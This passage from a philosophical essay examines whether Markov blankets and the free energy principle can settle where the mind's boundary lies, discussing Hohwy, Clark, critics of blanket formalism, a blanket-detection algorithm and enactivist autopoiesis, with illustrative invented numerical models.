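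Ramstead and colleagues hold that boundaries result from how a system behaves, while the phenomenon under study and the researcher's interests determine which boundary is relevant. A neurologist studying why a stroke left a man unable to speak will draw the boundary around the man's brain. An anthropologist studying how a ship's crew works out its position may draw it around several sailors, their charts and their instruments. Neither has to reject the other's choice. Ramstead and colleagues therefore combine pluralism about which boundaries exist with pluralism about methods. They add that the inside of each blanket can be statistically secluded while action ties the system to its surroundings.

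This works well as advice about research, and it explains why neuroscientists and anthropologists rarely feel they contradict each other. But it doesn't obviously answer the question that divides Hohwy from Clark. To explain why a pupil can do long division, we may need to mention the blackboard, the textbook and the teacher, but we don't conclude that the teacher is part of the pupil's mind. A good explanation can include things that lie outside the boundary of what it explains. Ramstead and colleagues could answer that there is nothing further to discover, and that "the mind" just names whichever system a good explanation of some cognitive ability needs. That position is coherent, but whether a man in a coma is in pain doesn't seem to depend on what interests his doctors.

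### Caterpillars, spectacles and lost canes

Clark also thinks that we choose among blankets according to what we want to explain, but he adds that the blankets change over time. His main example is a caterpillar, which crawls, eats leaves and doesn't mate, and then becomes a butterfly, which flies, drinks nectar and mates. Much of the butterfly's life would be surprising for a caterpillar. Suppose a model of the caterpillar gives the taste of nectar a probability of 0.001. The surprise when the animal first drinks is then −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats. Yet Clark says that the change helps the insect to persist, and he mentions the conjecture that young and adult forms can share a territory because they don't compete for food.

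Clark concludes that the self-evidencing system is the whole life cycle. Suppose that, in a model of the full cycle, the insect is an adult half the time and tastes nectar in 90% of its adult meals. Nectar then has a probability of 0.45 and a surprise of only 0.8 nats. (All these figures are invented.) Genes control the sequence of stages, and biologists can block some of them so that a caterpillar never turns into a pupa. By his figures, insects that undergo metamorphosis make up at least 40% of the world's animals.

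Clark therefore views agents as processes. He follows the philosopher of biology John Dupré, who says that a cat is a path from zygote to kitten to adult to death, and that its stages need nothing in common except their place on that path. Clark says an agent likewise builds and rebuilds its own boundaries, and he calls people "mentally metamorphic". An adult may think with pen and paper, for example, although a small child doesn't. If someone learned to use a lens implanted in her eye that detects infrared light, it would be odd to insist that her senses still ended at the old boundary. Clark sees little difference if she gets the same information from electronic glasses. He thinks something similar happens within the brain, where attention briefly links some areas and isolates others, creating short-lived blankets.

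The insect shows that an individual can outlast any particular boundary, which is a problem for anyone who identifies an agent with a fixed set of blanket states. It gives less support to the idea that tools become parts of us, because a butterfly's wings grow from the caterpillar's own tissue under the control of its own genes, while a woman buys her glasses from a shop. Clark anticipates this objection and answers that evolution also "expects" human beings to learn, in the same broad sense that it "expects" caterpillars to change. But a disposition to learn doesn't determine which of the things we learn to use become parts of us. A person also remains the same agent if she replaces her phone every two years, but if the phone changed owners that often, nobody would say that one agent had persisted through a series of people. So even if the boundary moves, the same organism seems to remain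 inside it.

Clark uses spectacles to explain how a thing can be inside the mind's boundary at one time and outside it at another. While a woman wears them, they help determine what evidence reaches her brain. When she loses them, they become another object in the world, which she has to look for with poorer evidence. The same goes for a blind person's cane. This answers the worry that one thing would have to be on both sides of a boundary at once.

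A moving boundary doesn't answer the same worry about a phone. Teoharie points out that anything inside a Markov blanket has to be an internal state, unless it is part of the blanket. A phone is not part of a person's sensory or motor system, so if it is inside the blanket, it has to be internal. But internal states have no direct contact with hidden causes, and the phone seems to be a hidden cause, since its owner can see it and pick it up. She does this while using it, so Clark can't say that the phone is inside at one time and outside at another. He can say that it is outside her brain's blanket and inside a larger one around her and the phone. For the larger system, the light that travels from screen to eye is internal, like a signal between two areas of the brain. That removes the contradiction, but it leaves two self-evidencing systems where there seemed to be one person.

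### How many agents does one person contain?

Hohwy thinks this is a serious drawback. On his theory, the input at an evidentiary boundary is evidence that an agent exists behind it. If one boundary surrounds Otto's nervous system and another surrounds Otto and his notebook, there are two overlapping agents. Hohwy calls this unattractive, though not inconceivable. He suggests that someone who rejects the extended mind could keep the neural boundary for the mind proper and still allow extended mental states in some weaker sense, without attributing them to an agent.

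Clark replies that we shouldn't identify a persisting agent with any fixed boundary, so an extra boundary doesn't have to mean an extra agent. He also notes that the body already contains many self-evidencing systems, including every microbe in the gut, and that nobody sees this as a problem.

Hohwy's objection also applies to his own view. He concedes that the cortex without its lowest level would still have an evidentiary boundary. The lowest level would then lie outside that boundary, as part of the external world. We can remove the next level, and the next, and find a smaller "agent" each time. Hohwy admits that this may be as unattractive as the extra agents he found in the extended mind.

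He later suggested that agents are systems that can compare the free energy they expect from different actions. This condition would probably exclude a gut microbe, but it doesn't help much here. If planning depends more on the higher levels of the cortex than on the lowest, the smaller system might satisfy the condition almost as well as the whole brain.

Hohwy considers two solutions. One is to accept all the agents and pick out the relevant one by the contrast we want to explain. If we ask why Otto walked to 53rd Street rather than 40th, the answer depends on the address in his notebook, so the relevant agent might include the notebook. If we ask why he went to a museum rather than a cinema, the answer is that he likes paintings, and the notebook is irrelevant. Hohwy points out that this approach would allow a generous attitude towards the extended mind. It is also very close to what Ramstead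 and colleagues recommend.

Hohwy worries that this way out may let us change the subject without noticing. "Otto knows the address" may be true of Otto with his notebook and false of Otto without it. If someone argues that Otto knows the address, and therefore that the man asleep in bed with the notebook in another room knows it, she has used one name for two agents. The danger is real, but a careful speaker can avoid it by saying which agent she means. Hohwy prefers his other way out, ranking the agents. Whether he can rank them also matters for a more serious charge, that his account of the brain as layered is inconsistent.

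### Does a layered brain contradict itself?

In *Tools for Thought*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Antwerp, Van Es (2021) makes the charge by supposing that the brain has four layers, from A, the highest, to D, the closest to the senses. On Hohwy's account, a system must infer and represent whatever lies outside its evidentiary boundary, but needn't represent what lies inside. Layer A has its own boundary, and B is outside it, so A must represent B. But A and B together also form a system with a boundary, and B is inside that one, so as part of this larger system, A doesn't have to represent B. A therefore both must and needn't represent B, depending on which system we consider, although nothing in the brain has changed.

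One could reply that the boundary depends on our point of view. Van Es objects that what a system has to infer about the world can't depend on someone else's point of view. Another reply is that only some boundaries require representation, perhaps the outermost one or the one around the system that does best in the long run. He answers that "outermost" has no clear meaning if societies have blankets too, and that the system that does best may change with circumstances. He also asks why a boundary should require representation in one place when boundaries of the same kind elsewhere do not. The last reply he considers is that we must accept whatever the mathematics implies. According to van Es, the mathematics shows only that a scientist who knew A's states could infer something about B, not that A represents anything.

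The charge of outright contradiction seems too strong. Hohwy can say that A must represent B and that the larger system AB need not represent B, because A and AB are different systems. Similarly, a company can have a figure in its accounts that its sales team still has to ask for. Van Es gets a contradiction only by assuming that whatever is available to the whole is available to each of its parts, which Hohwy doesn't need to accept.

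But the reply weakens Hohwy's position in another way. If A has to infer the states of B, the next layer of cortex, then A is cut off from B in the same way as the brain is cut off from a tree. Being on the far side of an evidentiary boundary then isn't enough to put something outside the mind, because much of the mind is on the far side of such a boundary too. Hohwy needs to explain why one of these boundaries separates mind from world when the others only separate parts of a mind.

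### Which system does best in the long run?

Hohwy ranks the candidate agents. The one that deserves attention, he says, is whichever system does best, over a long period, at returning to a set of states that is limited "but not too small". A man with a gun may briefly reduce his prediction error by shooting a tiger, but the man and the gun don't form a system that keeps its error low over a lifetime. Hohwy thinks agents smaller than the nervous system can't actively visit enough states, and extended agents don't keep their entropy low for long enough.

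It is hard to get this result from the measure itself. A system that visits N states equally often has an entropy of ln N. Suppose, with invented and absurdly small numbers, that the systems centred on a spider compare like this:

| System | States visited equally often | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher levels of the nervous system | 2 | 0.69 |
| Whole nervous system | 4 | 1.39 |
| Whole spider | 8 | 2.08 |
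| Spider and web | 16 | 2.77 |

When we count separate states like this, adding parts to a system can never lower its entropy. The smallest system therefore always has the lowest entropy, or ties for it, which is presumably why Hohwy adds that the set must not be too small. But the result then depends on the minimum size. If an agent needs at least 3 states, the agent is the nervous system. If it needs 5, it is the whole spider, and if it needs 9, it is the spider together with its web. Hohwy doesn't give a minimum, and it's hard to see how to choose one without already having an opinion about which system is the agent.

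Friston, whom Hohwy cites for a similar argument, doesn't provide a way to rank boundaries either. His argument covers any system that has a Markov blanket and is ergodic, which roughly means that over a long enough time it spends a fixed proportion of its time in each of its states. He says that an animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. His argument applies to all of these systems.

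Hohwy names two different systems as the one that does best. In one passage it is "the traditional, un-extended biological organism", and a few pages later it is the organism's nervous system. Dependence alone doesn't settle which of them persists. A brain without a blood supply leaves its characteristic states within minutes, which seems to favor the organism, but the brain also depends on the oxygen in the room.

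Hohwy's own definition of surprise gives a better reason to choose the organism. Unsurprising states are those that define the creature's phenotype, which includes traits like body temperature and a way of feeding that belong to the animal and not to its brain. This is where Kirchhoff and Kiverstein move the blanket out to the body. Ramstead and colleagues go further and count the niche to which an animal has adapted as part of its phenotype, which would include the web. Hohwy might object that the web isn't there in the long run, since many spiders rebuild theirs every day, but the human gut replaces its lining every few days and is still part of the body.

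Doing well in the long run may also be the wrong thing to measure. After brain death, machines can keep a patient's heart and kidneys working for weeks. The body stays within many of its usual limits, but hardly anyone thinks a mind remains. This supports Hohwy's view that the brain matters most, but it undermines his criterion, because the body persists without thinking. An old pine tree also persists, revisiting a limited set of states for thousands of years. Hohwy can exclude the tree by considering only systems that minimize prediction error in his sense, but then that condition mostly determines what counts as the mind, and persistence only decides between systems that meet it equally well.

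Metamorphosis causes a further problem because the result depends on how long the long run is. Imagine an insect that spends a month as a caterpillar moving evenly among 10 states, then a month as a butterfly moving evenly among 10 others. Its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, over the first month and ln 20, or 3.00 nats, over both. If a month is long enough, the caterpillar does better than the whole insect because its entropy is lower, and the butterfly is a second agent that does equally well. If only a whole lifetime counts, neither stage lasts long enough to qualify. That leaves the whole insect, but it never returns to its caterpillar states after it changes, so it doesn't fit the criterion very well either.

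Hohwy could look for something in the nervous system that persists through metamorphosis. Some learning does persist, since moths can still avoid a smell they learned to associate with electric shocks as caterpillars. But metamorphosis also rebuilds much of the nervous system, and the sequence that makes nectar unsurprising for the adult is in the genes, not in the caterpillar brain's predictions. If any system keeps its surprise low from egg to butterfly, it is the developing organism. To apply the criterion, we first have to decide that the caterpillar and the butterfly are one creature, and we can't determine that from the entropy of their states.

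## Does the mathematics of Markov blankets single out one boundary?

Measuring how well a system persists doesn't tell us which of its boundaries is the boundary of its mind. The definition of a Markov blanket doesn't either, because more than one of the proposed boundaries meets it. Hohwy and Clark therefore can't settle their dispute by calculation, as a model of Otto with four variables shows.

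### Otto in four variables

Let w be the museum's actual street number, n the number in Otto's notebook, s the signal from his eyes and b his brain's estimate of the number. We treat all four as normally distributed and measure each in its own standard deviations. Each variable directly affects only the next, and neighbours correlate at 0.8. Correlations multiply along a chain like this, so notebook and brain correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and world and brain at 0.8³ = 0.512.

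The partial correlation measures how far two variables, x and y, still go together once we know a third, z:

ρ(x, y | z) = (ρ(x, y) − ρ(x, z) ρ(y, z)) / √[(1 − ρ(x, z)²)(1 − ρ(y, z)²)]

If the top line is zero, normally distributed variables are independent given z. Suppose we know the signal from Otto's eyes. The top line is then 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0 for notebook and brain, and 0.512 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0 for world and brain. The eyes therefore form a blanket around the brain, which is roughly Hohwy's boundary. If we know the notebook instead, the top line is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0 for world and eyes, and 0.512 − 0.8 × 0.64 = 0 for world and brain. So the notebook forms a blanket around the eyes and brain together, much as the spider's thread did around its receptors and nervous system.

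Both boundaries satisfy the definition exactly. Choosing the smallest blanket wouldn't decide between them, since each consists of a single variable. The numbers don't even show which end of the chain is the mind, because they are the same in both directions.

Suppose that Otto can also read street signs, so that the world affects his eyes directly. Let the signal from his eyes depend on the notebook with a weight of 0.4 and on the world with a weight of 0.5, plus enough noise to keep its variance at 1. The notebook and the eyes still correlate at 0.8, but the world and the eyes now correlate at 0.82, and the world and the brain at 0.656. Given the notebook, the partial correlation is 0.5 between the world and the eyes, and 0.31 between the world and the brain. The notebook alone is therefore no longer a blanket, though the eyes still are.

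Finally, we can split the brain in the original chain into the visual cortex and the rest, again with correlations of 0.8 between neighbours. The rest of the brain correlates with the eyes at 0.64, but this correlation disappears once we know the state of the visual cortex, so the visual cortex forms a smaller boundary inside the brain.

| Model | Variable we know | World and brain before | World and brain after |
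|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | Eyes | 0.51 | 0 |
| Original chain | Notebook | 0.51 | 0 |
| Direct link added | Eyes | 0.66 | 0 |
| Direct link added | Notebook | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Brain split in two | Visual cortex | 0.41 (rest of brain) | 0 |

Whether Otto can see street signs is a fact about him, and together with the formalism it rules out a boundary that someone might have proposed. Splitting his brain into two variables, by contrast, changes only the model. Merging his eyes and brain into one variable would also change only the model, but it would remove Hohwy's boundary and leave the notebook as the only candidate.

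Splitting the eyes into parts can also make the notebook part of a blanket again. Suppose one part of the eyes sees the page and another sees the street. The notebook and the street-viewing part then form a blanket around the page-viewing part and the brain, and both are needed. So describing the same facts in more detail may restore a boundary that they seemed to exclude.

### Boundaries in the model and boundaries in the world

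This dependence on the model is central to *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, which appeared with commentaries in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022. They distinguish two things called Markov blankets. A Pearl blanket belongs to a statistical model and helps with calculations. In one example, a network has 20 variables and the blanket of one of them has six members. A statistician who knows those six can ignore the other 13 when estimating that variable. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world, where an agent meets its surroundings.

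They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist. They use "reification" for the mistake of treating a feature of a model as a feature of the thing modelled, like expecting a map of a mountain to be steep. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about agents from blankets has to add premises about how the model relates to the world, because, they write, "metaphysical consequences require metaphysical premises". The conclusion then depends mostly on those added premises.

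They show the gap between the two with the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, motor neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's cortex can make the same neurons fire. If we take the cortical command as the internal state, their firing is its child and the hammer is that child's other parent. The hammer therefore belongs to the blanket under the formal definition, just as the sprinkler belonged to the blanket of last night's rain. This is statistically correct, but nobody thinks the hammer is part of the surface where the patient meets the world.

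Bruineberg and colleagues consider the reply that the model is too coarse, and think it leads to a regress. The hammer acts on a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which excites a receptor, so the receptor would replace the hammer in a more detailed model. They think the regress follows because we can always find a cause still closer to the neuron, and they quote Anderson, who sees no way to stop before the ions at the last gate. We also can't settle the question by asking for the most accurate network, because researchers choose the network that accounts for their data most economically, and that depends on what they measured. Data from a brain scanner that records blood flow in small blocks of tissue can't support a model with boundaries around single neurons.

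The criticism applies most directly to claims that the formalism alone is enough to identify boundaries. Ramstead and colleagues wrote that they were "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries", and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein offered blankets as "precise criteria for demarcating the boundaries of the mind". It applies less directly to Hohwy, who openly adds premises about inference and representation. His conclusion depends on those premises, which the mathematics of blankets does not support.

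In their commentary *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, Menary and Gillett (2022) agree with the target article's main claims but think that neither kind of blanket, even once distinguished from the other, can settle the debate over extended minds. Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz, also commenting, objected that the distinction is too sharp, because readings of a blanket lie on a continuum from a mere tool to a real boundary. This reasonably describes scientific models, many of which are partly accurate. But Hohwy's boundary and Clark's could occupy the same place on the continuum, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

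### Can we find the blanket before we find the mind?

In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin grants for the sake of argument that blankets are real boundaries, but argues that we still can't use them to determine whether minds extend. He thinks minds do extend, so he isn't defending internalism. He points out that a blanket is defined relative to a chosen variable or set of variables, so a network has no single blanket independent of that choice. To find the blanket of Otto's mind, we first have to say which variables make up his mind, which is what we wanted to find out.

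Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" followed particles moving through a viscous fluid. A third of the particles could not affect the others electrochemically. Friston recorded which particles affected which, labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal", and then traced their blanket, which formed a ring around them, rather like a cell membrane. But he chose the number eight, and a different number would probably have put the ring elsewhere. Bruineberg and colleagues add that he recorded only electrochemical influences, although the particles also pushed and pulled one another mechanically, and that he gave no reason for leaving the mechanical influences out.

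We could avoid the circle by working out the blanket of every possible set of variables and then choosing among the results, without first deciding which set is the mind. Facchin replies that if we need a criterion to choose among many blankets, that criterion determines whether minds extend, and the blankets only supply the candidates. He also rejects the criterion that defenders of nested blankets usually give, which is that the right blanket depends on what we want to explain. A scientist may want to explain only what the hippocampus does, but this doesn't make the hippocampus the whole mind.

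I think this is the stronger half of his case. The circle depends on choosing the inside first, and a search doesn't require that, though we still have to make a choice at the end. Facchin also worries that a blanket may not look like a boundary at all. Divorce, unemployment and humiliation all correlate with depression, so a good statistical model of someone's state of mind might include them in its blanket, even though being divorced is not part of any surface between a person's mind and the world.

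### When does a living system have a blanket?

So far we have assumed that the blankets exist. The definition guarantees this in a network without loops, but animals act on what they sense, which creates loops, so the guarantee no longer holds. Friston originally argued that because inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states, they are independent given those states. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither condition implies the other.

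Their proof uses systems of four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. In one system, every influence that Friston's pattern allows has the same strength (−2/3), and the external and internal states do not influence each other directly. Yet in the long run, these two states have a partial correlation of 36/236, or about 0.15, given the sensory and active states. In another system, the external and internal states do influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are independent given the other two. For the family of systems they study, the pattern of influence produces a blanket only at a few exact settings.

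A doorbell shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a caller rang a woman's bell in the last minute, and that both would remember it if so. If we know only that the bell is now silent, the probability that she remembers a ring is 0.1. If we then learn that the caller remembers ringing, it rises to 1. The bell is the only link between them, but knowing its present state doesn't make their memories independent, because both depend on what it did earlier. If we had a recording of the bell for the whole minute, learning what the caller remembers wouldn't change the probability that she remembers a ring.

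In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, another of the 2022 commentaries, Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl argued more generally that there is rarely reason to expect inside and outside to be independent given only the present sensory and active states. They added that, under mild assumptions, the two are independent given the history of those states.

As Biehl and colleagues note, if the inside and outside are independent given a blanket, the internal states can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does. In the chain of four variables, Otto's eyes correlate with the world at 0.64 and his brain at only 0.512. This is awkward for the view that minds infer a hidden world from behind a momentary blanket, because it is unclear why we should credit the beliefs to the internal states. A brain can remember things that the eyes no longer show, but then the sense organs at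 that moment are not a blanket. A woman counting the windows of her house from abroad, for example, knows something about the house that isn't in her current sensory input, so her brain and her house are not independent given that input.

Biehl and colleagues also show that the original argument fails to establish that the internal states appear to perform Bayesian inference. A later version adds an assumption that avoids some of the problems, but combining this assumption with Friston's pattern stops the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones, which makes "sensory" a strange name for them. Biehl and colleagues stress that their critique doesn't affect models that assume an agent that minimizes free energy. Hohwy's strong form of prediction error minimization survives because it makes an assumption of this kind and doesn't need to derive the agent from the mathematics.

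Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. They found that blankets appeared only within a very narrow range of settings, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. They compare the underlying confusion to one familiar to neuroscientists, which is mistaking joint activity in two brain areas for a direct fibre connection between them.

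Their other main result is that the theory, at best, describes how a system's states change on average, over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state. This average leaves out how the system got there. They compare it to saying that the members of a population maximize their fitness on average, which would be little help in predicting what any particular animal will do next.

Defenders of the principle accepted much of this. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discuss an ambiguity that the critics had found in earlier papers, but think the critics misinterpret the relation between surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls two of the critics' derivations largely correct but doesn't consider them fatal to the principle. He conjectures that the principle regains its explanatory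 power if we apply it to whole paths through time instead of momentary states. In a separate reply, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa worked out when a sparse pattern of influence produces a blanket, for systems whose long-run distribution is Gaussian. This makes the claim more precise, but the claim no longer covers every system with a sparse pattern of influence.

The move to paths is the more important reply because it handles the doorbell example. A path is a full history over time, which here means a complete recording of the bell. If the inside and outside never affect each other directly, and the noise in each part is independent, then the inside and outside are independent given the complete path of whatever lies between them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) adopts this version and states that systems with the right pattern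 of influence don't generally have blankets in their long-run distributions.

This way of ensuring that blankets exist makes it harder to single one out. The path of Otto's eyes separates his brain from the world, but if he sees the world only through his notebook, the notebook's path does too. The path of his visual cortex also separates the rest of his brain from his eyes. Beck and Ramstead point out that every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket, which makes the definition too broad to be useful in practice. Earlier authors had required that a blanket always consist of the same elements. That excludes a flame, which keeps moving to new fuel, but it still counts any stretch of an unlit fuse as a thing.

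### An algorithm that looks for blankets

Beck and Ramstead therefore search data for useful boundaries. If each of 20 elements can be inside a boundary, on it or outside it, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to label them at a single moment, and the labels may change from one moment to the next.

Their algorithm starts from recordings of many small elements, such as the temperatures at different points along a fuse. At each moment, it labels every element as object, boundary or environment. A label can change, but never directly from environment to object or back. Three sets of hidden variables summarize what the object (o), the boundary (b) and the environment (e) are doing. In the simplest version, their values at the next moment, marked with a prime, follow linear rules:

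e′ = A₁e + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃e + A₄b + A₅o + noise

o′ = A₆b + A₇o + noise

The rule for e′ contains no o, and the rule for o′ contains no e, so the object and its environment affect each other only through the boundary. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the labels, uses them to estimate the hidden variables, and then adjusts the rules. Its score, negative free energy, rises with accuracy and falls with complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the best score.

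They tested the new algorithm on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method that assumes a fixed blanket found one object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly when they collided. Its next most common labelling made the stationary balls the boundary, with a moving ball as the object on one side and as the environment on the other. People also see the cradle in both ways, as one pendulum or as two groups of balls.

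With 200 simulated burns of a fuse, the algorithm usually found the flame and followed it, placing the boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. Some runs produced solutions that scored worse and treated the burned part behind the flame as the object. In the best solutions, the environment variable tracked the flame's position, while the internal variable mostly tracked the heat the flame released. This doesn't fit well with the idea that what is inside a blanket tracks what is outside.

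Another test used the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles in one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. Beck and Ramstead also simulated particles that gather into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, two forms of the membrane and two forms of the nucleus. It classified the membrane as a new object when it changed form, though a biologist might describe it as the same membrane. If the algorithm did the same with a caterpillar that became a butterfly, it would count them as two things, while Clark considers them one.

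These results clearly depend on the modeller's choices, including what to measure, how many objects to allow, how many variables to give each one, how many different roles an element can play and whether the rules are linear. Beck and Ramstead admit that the linear rules treat any more complicated behaviour as noise, and that the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction. But the answers aren't arbitrary, because with the same data and settings, some labellings score better than others. For example, a labelling that picks out the flame scores better than one that picks out the ashes.

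This answers part of Facchin's objection, because the modeller doesn't have to name the internal elements in advance. She does have to accept the criterion that the best boundaries give the simplest description of the whole system. Beck and Ramstead say they had to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" (the free energy principle) to get this criterion. They also point out that a good label reduces the observer's surprise at the data. The principle is usually stated instead as a claim that things minimize their own surprise.

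Simplicity is a doubtful criterion for finding minds, though a sensible one for finding objects. An algorithm that tracked everything moving along 53rd Street would probably group Otto with both his notebook and his coat, because all three travel together. None of the four tests involved a nervous system or a person using a tool, and even if one had, we would still need a further reason to treat the object it found as a thinker.

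Beck and Ramstead say they don't mean to give labelled objects any metaphysical significance. This is a much more modest position than Ramstead's in 2019, when he, Kirchhoff and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems ontological.

### Blankets as idealizations

Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) treats models in the sciences of the mind as idealizations, which are deliberate simplifications known to be false, such as a plane without friction. A Markov blanket that perfectly separates a living thing from its surroundings seems likely to be one.

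This need not make blankets mere fictions. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Ian Robertson argue that critics commit a "literalist fallacy" when they infer that a model is only an instrument because its features don't literally match the world. Astronomers treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, but the planets are still real. In the same way, a cell can have a real boundary that a blanket describes imperfectly.

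This view creates more trouble for Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's 2019 proposal than realism does. If a blanket is an idealized description of a boundary, we need some other way to find the boundary first, just as astronomers know where a planet is before they treat it as a point. Different idealizations of one thing can also be equally good for different purposes, as when an engineer treats water as a continuous fluid and a chemist treats it as molecules. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein can still say that blankets describe extended minds well, but they would have to give up the claim that blankets provide a precise criterion for deciding which minds extend.

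If no real blanket is perfect, we can also compare boundaries by how much influence gets past each one. In the model with street signs, the partial correlation between world and brain is 0.31 when we control for the notebook and zero when we control for the eyes. Real life is probably similar, because the world constantly affects Otto without going through his notebook but seldom without going through his body. This counts against drawing the boundary at the notebook alone.

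The mathematics doesn't clearly favour a boundary around the nervous system. When Otto drinks a glass of wine, alcohol passes from his gut into his blood and then into his brain, where it acts on neurons directly. His receptors register the taste, but the alcohol's effect on those neurons doesn't pass through the receptors. A boundary around the whole body accounts for this easily, since the wine crosses it at the mouth. Hohwy could extend his boundary to include the walls of the brain's blood vessels. But those walls are not sense organs, and it would be strange to say that the alcohol passing through them is evidence from which the brain infers that Otto has been drinking.

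## Is a self-evidencing system enactive in the enactivists' own sense?

If the wine in Otto's glass is a good reason to draw the boundary around his whole body, Hohwy is wrong, but it doesn't follow that the enactivists are right. A corpse's skin encloses a whole body, yet that body has none of the self-sustaining activity that enactivists call cognition. Several defenders of the free energy principle still present it as a mathematical version of enactivism. To judge whether it is, we need a few of the enactivists' technical terms, which are easiest to explain with a single cell.

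### What enactivists require of a cell

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and thereby sets itself apart as a unit in space. In a bacterium, for example, enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes and their ingredients close enough together to react.

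Lasting a long time isn't enough for autopoiesis. A salt crystal forms without outside direction, keeps its shape and may outlive any bacterium, but it doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it. An autopoietic system also doesn't have to keep the same material. Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's structure, the particular components it has now, from its organization, the relations that make it a system of its kind. A bacterium can replace almost all its molecules and keep its organization.

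Operational closure extends the idea beyond chemistry. A network is operationally closed when each of its processes depends on at least one of the others and helps at least one of the others to continue. A closed network may still need sugar, water and heat from outside. Closure is precarious when the processes would run down without the network.

An invented cell shows how this works. It has 100 units of membrane (M) and 100 of enzymes (E), and a tenth of each breaks down every hour. The enzymes build new membrane, and the membrane holds in the ingredients for new enzymes. If a prime marks the amount an hour later, then

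M′ = 0.9M + 0.1E

E′ = 0.9E + 0.1M

Both amounts stay at 100, although only 8% of the original material is left after a day. Now suppose a poison stops the production of enzymes, so that the second rule becomes E′ = 0.9E:

| Hours after the poison | Enzymes | Membrane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 74 |
| 24 | 8 | 29 |
| 48 | 0.6 | 4 |

The poison never touches the membrane, but the membrane disappears anyway because nothing is left to rebuild it.

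Most enactivists now think that a mind needs more than self-production. If the invented cell suddenly loses half its membrane, the two amounts settle at 75 each, and after a second such loss they settle at about 56. The cell goes on making itself, but each injury leaves it closer to death, and it does nothing to counter this. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added a requirement he called adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment so as to avoid an approaching breakdown. A cell that built membrane faster whenever its membrane thinned would have a simple form of adaptivity.

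Adaptivity makes sense-making possible, because things can be good or bad for the cell and it can respond accordingly. A bacterium swims towards sugar, but sugar is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says enactivists regard an organism's environment as a "domain of significance", which a purely physical description would leave out.

### The case for a match

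This clearly resembles self-evidencing, and Hohwy himself treats the two as related. Clark quotes the enactivist philosopher Evan Thompson, who describes a cell emerging from a molecular soup by making its own boundary and dissolving back into the soup if it stops. He pairs this with Friston's remark that a cell's surface may be a Markov blanket, whereas a candle flame can't have one because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface. Clark concludes that enactivism is "potentially in perfect harmony" with the free energy principle. Ramstead and colleagues also describe a cell as assembling a boundary that it must then maintain, and they think it is fairly straightforward to show that a Markov blanket expresses operational closure in statistical form.

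Friston and the neuroscientist Micah Allen made a longer case in 2018. They began with theories that the brain predicts signals from the heart and gut as well as from the eyes and ears. These theories are described as embodied, but the philosopher Shaun Gallagher compares them to an invasion of body snatchers, because they replace the body with a representation of it in the brain. Allen and Friston agreed that prediction error minimization alone could never extend an account of the mind beyond the brain, but they thought the free energy principle could.

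They were also responding to the well-known puzzle of why a brain that works only to avoid prediction error doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. One reply is that brains expect not to be in dark rooms, but a theorist who can invent expectations freely can explain any behaviour. Allen and Friston tried to derive the expectations from the creature's existence. A creature that persists behind a Markov blanket behaves as if it were gathering evidence for the existence of a creature of its kind, which leads bats to caves and humans to other people. Allen and Friston called this activity autopoiesis because it preserves the creature's internal states and their blanket. They concluded that the body is also part of the model, because a creature's limbs help determine what it can expect to do.

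This is a reasonable answer to the dark-room problem, since a person who expected to stay in a dark room would starve. The problem is the last step, from preserving a boundary to producing one. Imagine a fatty bubble in a laboratory with the same amounts of membrane and enzymes as the invented cell. Its enzymes make nothing, but a pump measures both amounts and adds fresh membrane and enzymes according to the same two rules. Any probability we calculate from M and E is the same for the bubble as for the cell, and so are surprise and free energy, even though only the cell makes its own parts.

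A fuller model would include the pump and show that the bubble fails when the pump does, as a defender can point out. But it would add the pump only as one more influence. A Markov blanket depends on which variables carry information about which others, and its definition doesn't distinguish an influence that produces a part from one that only alters it, which is the distinction autopoiesis depends on.

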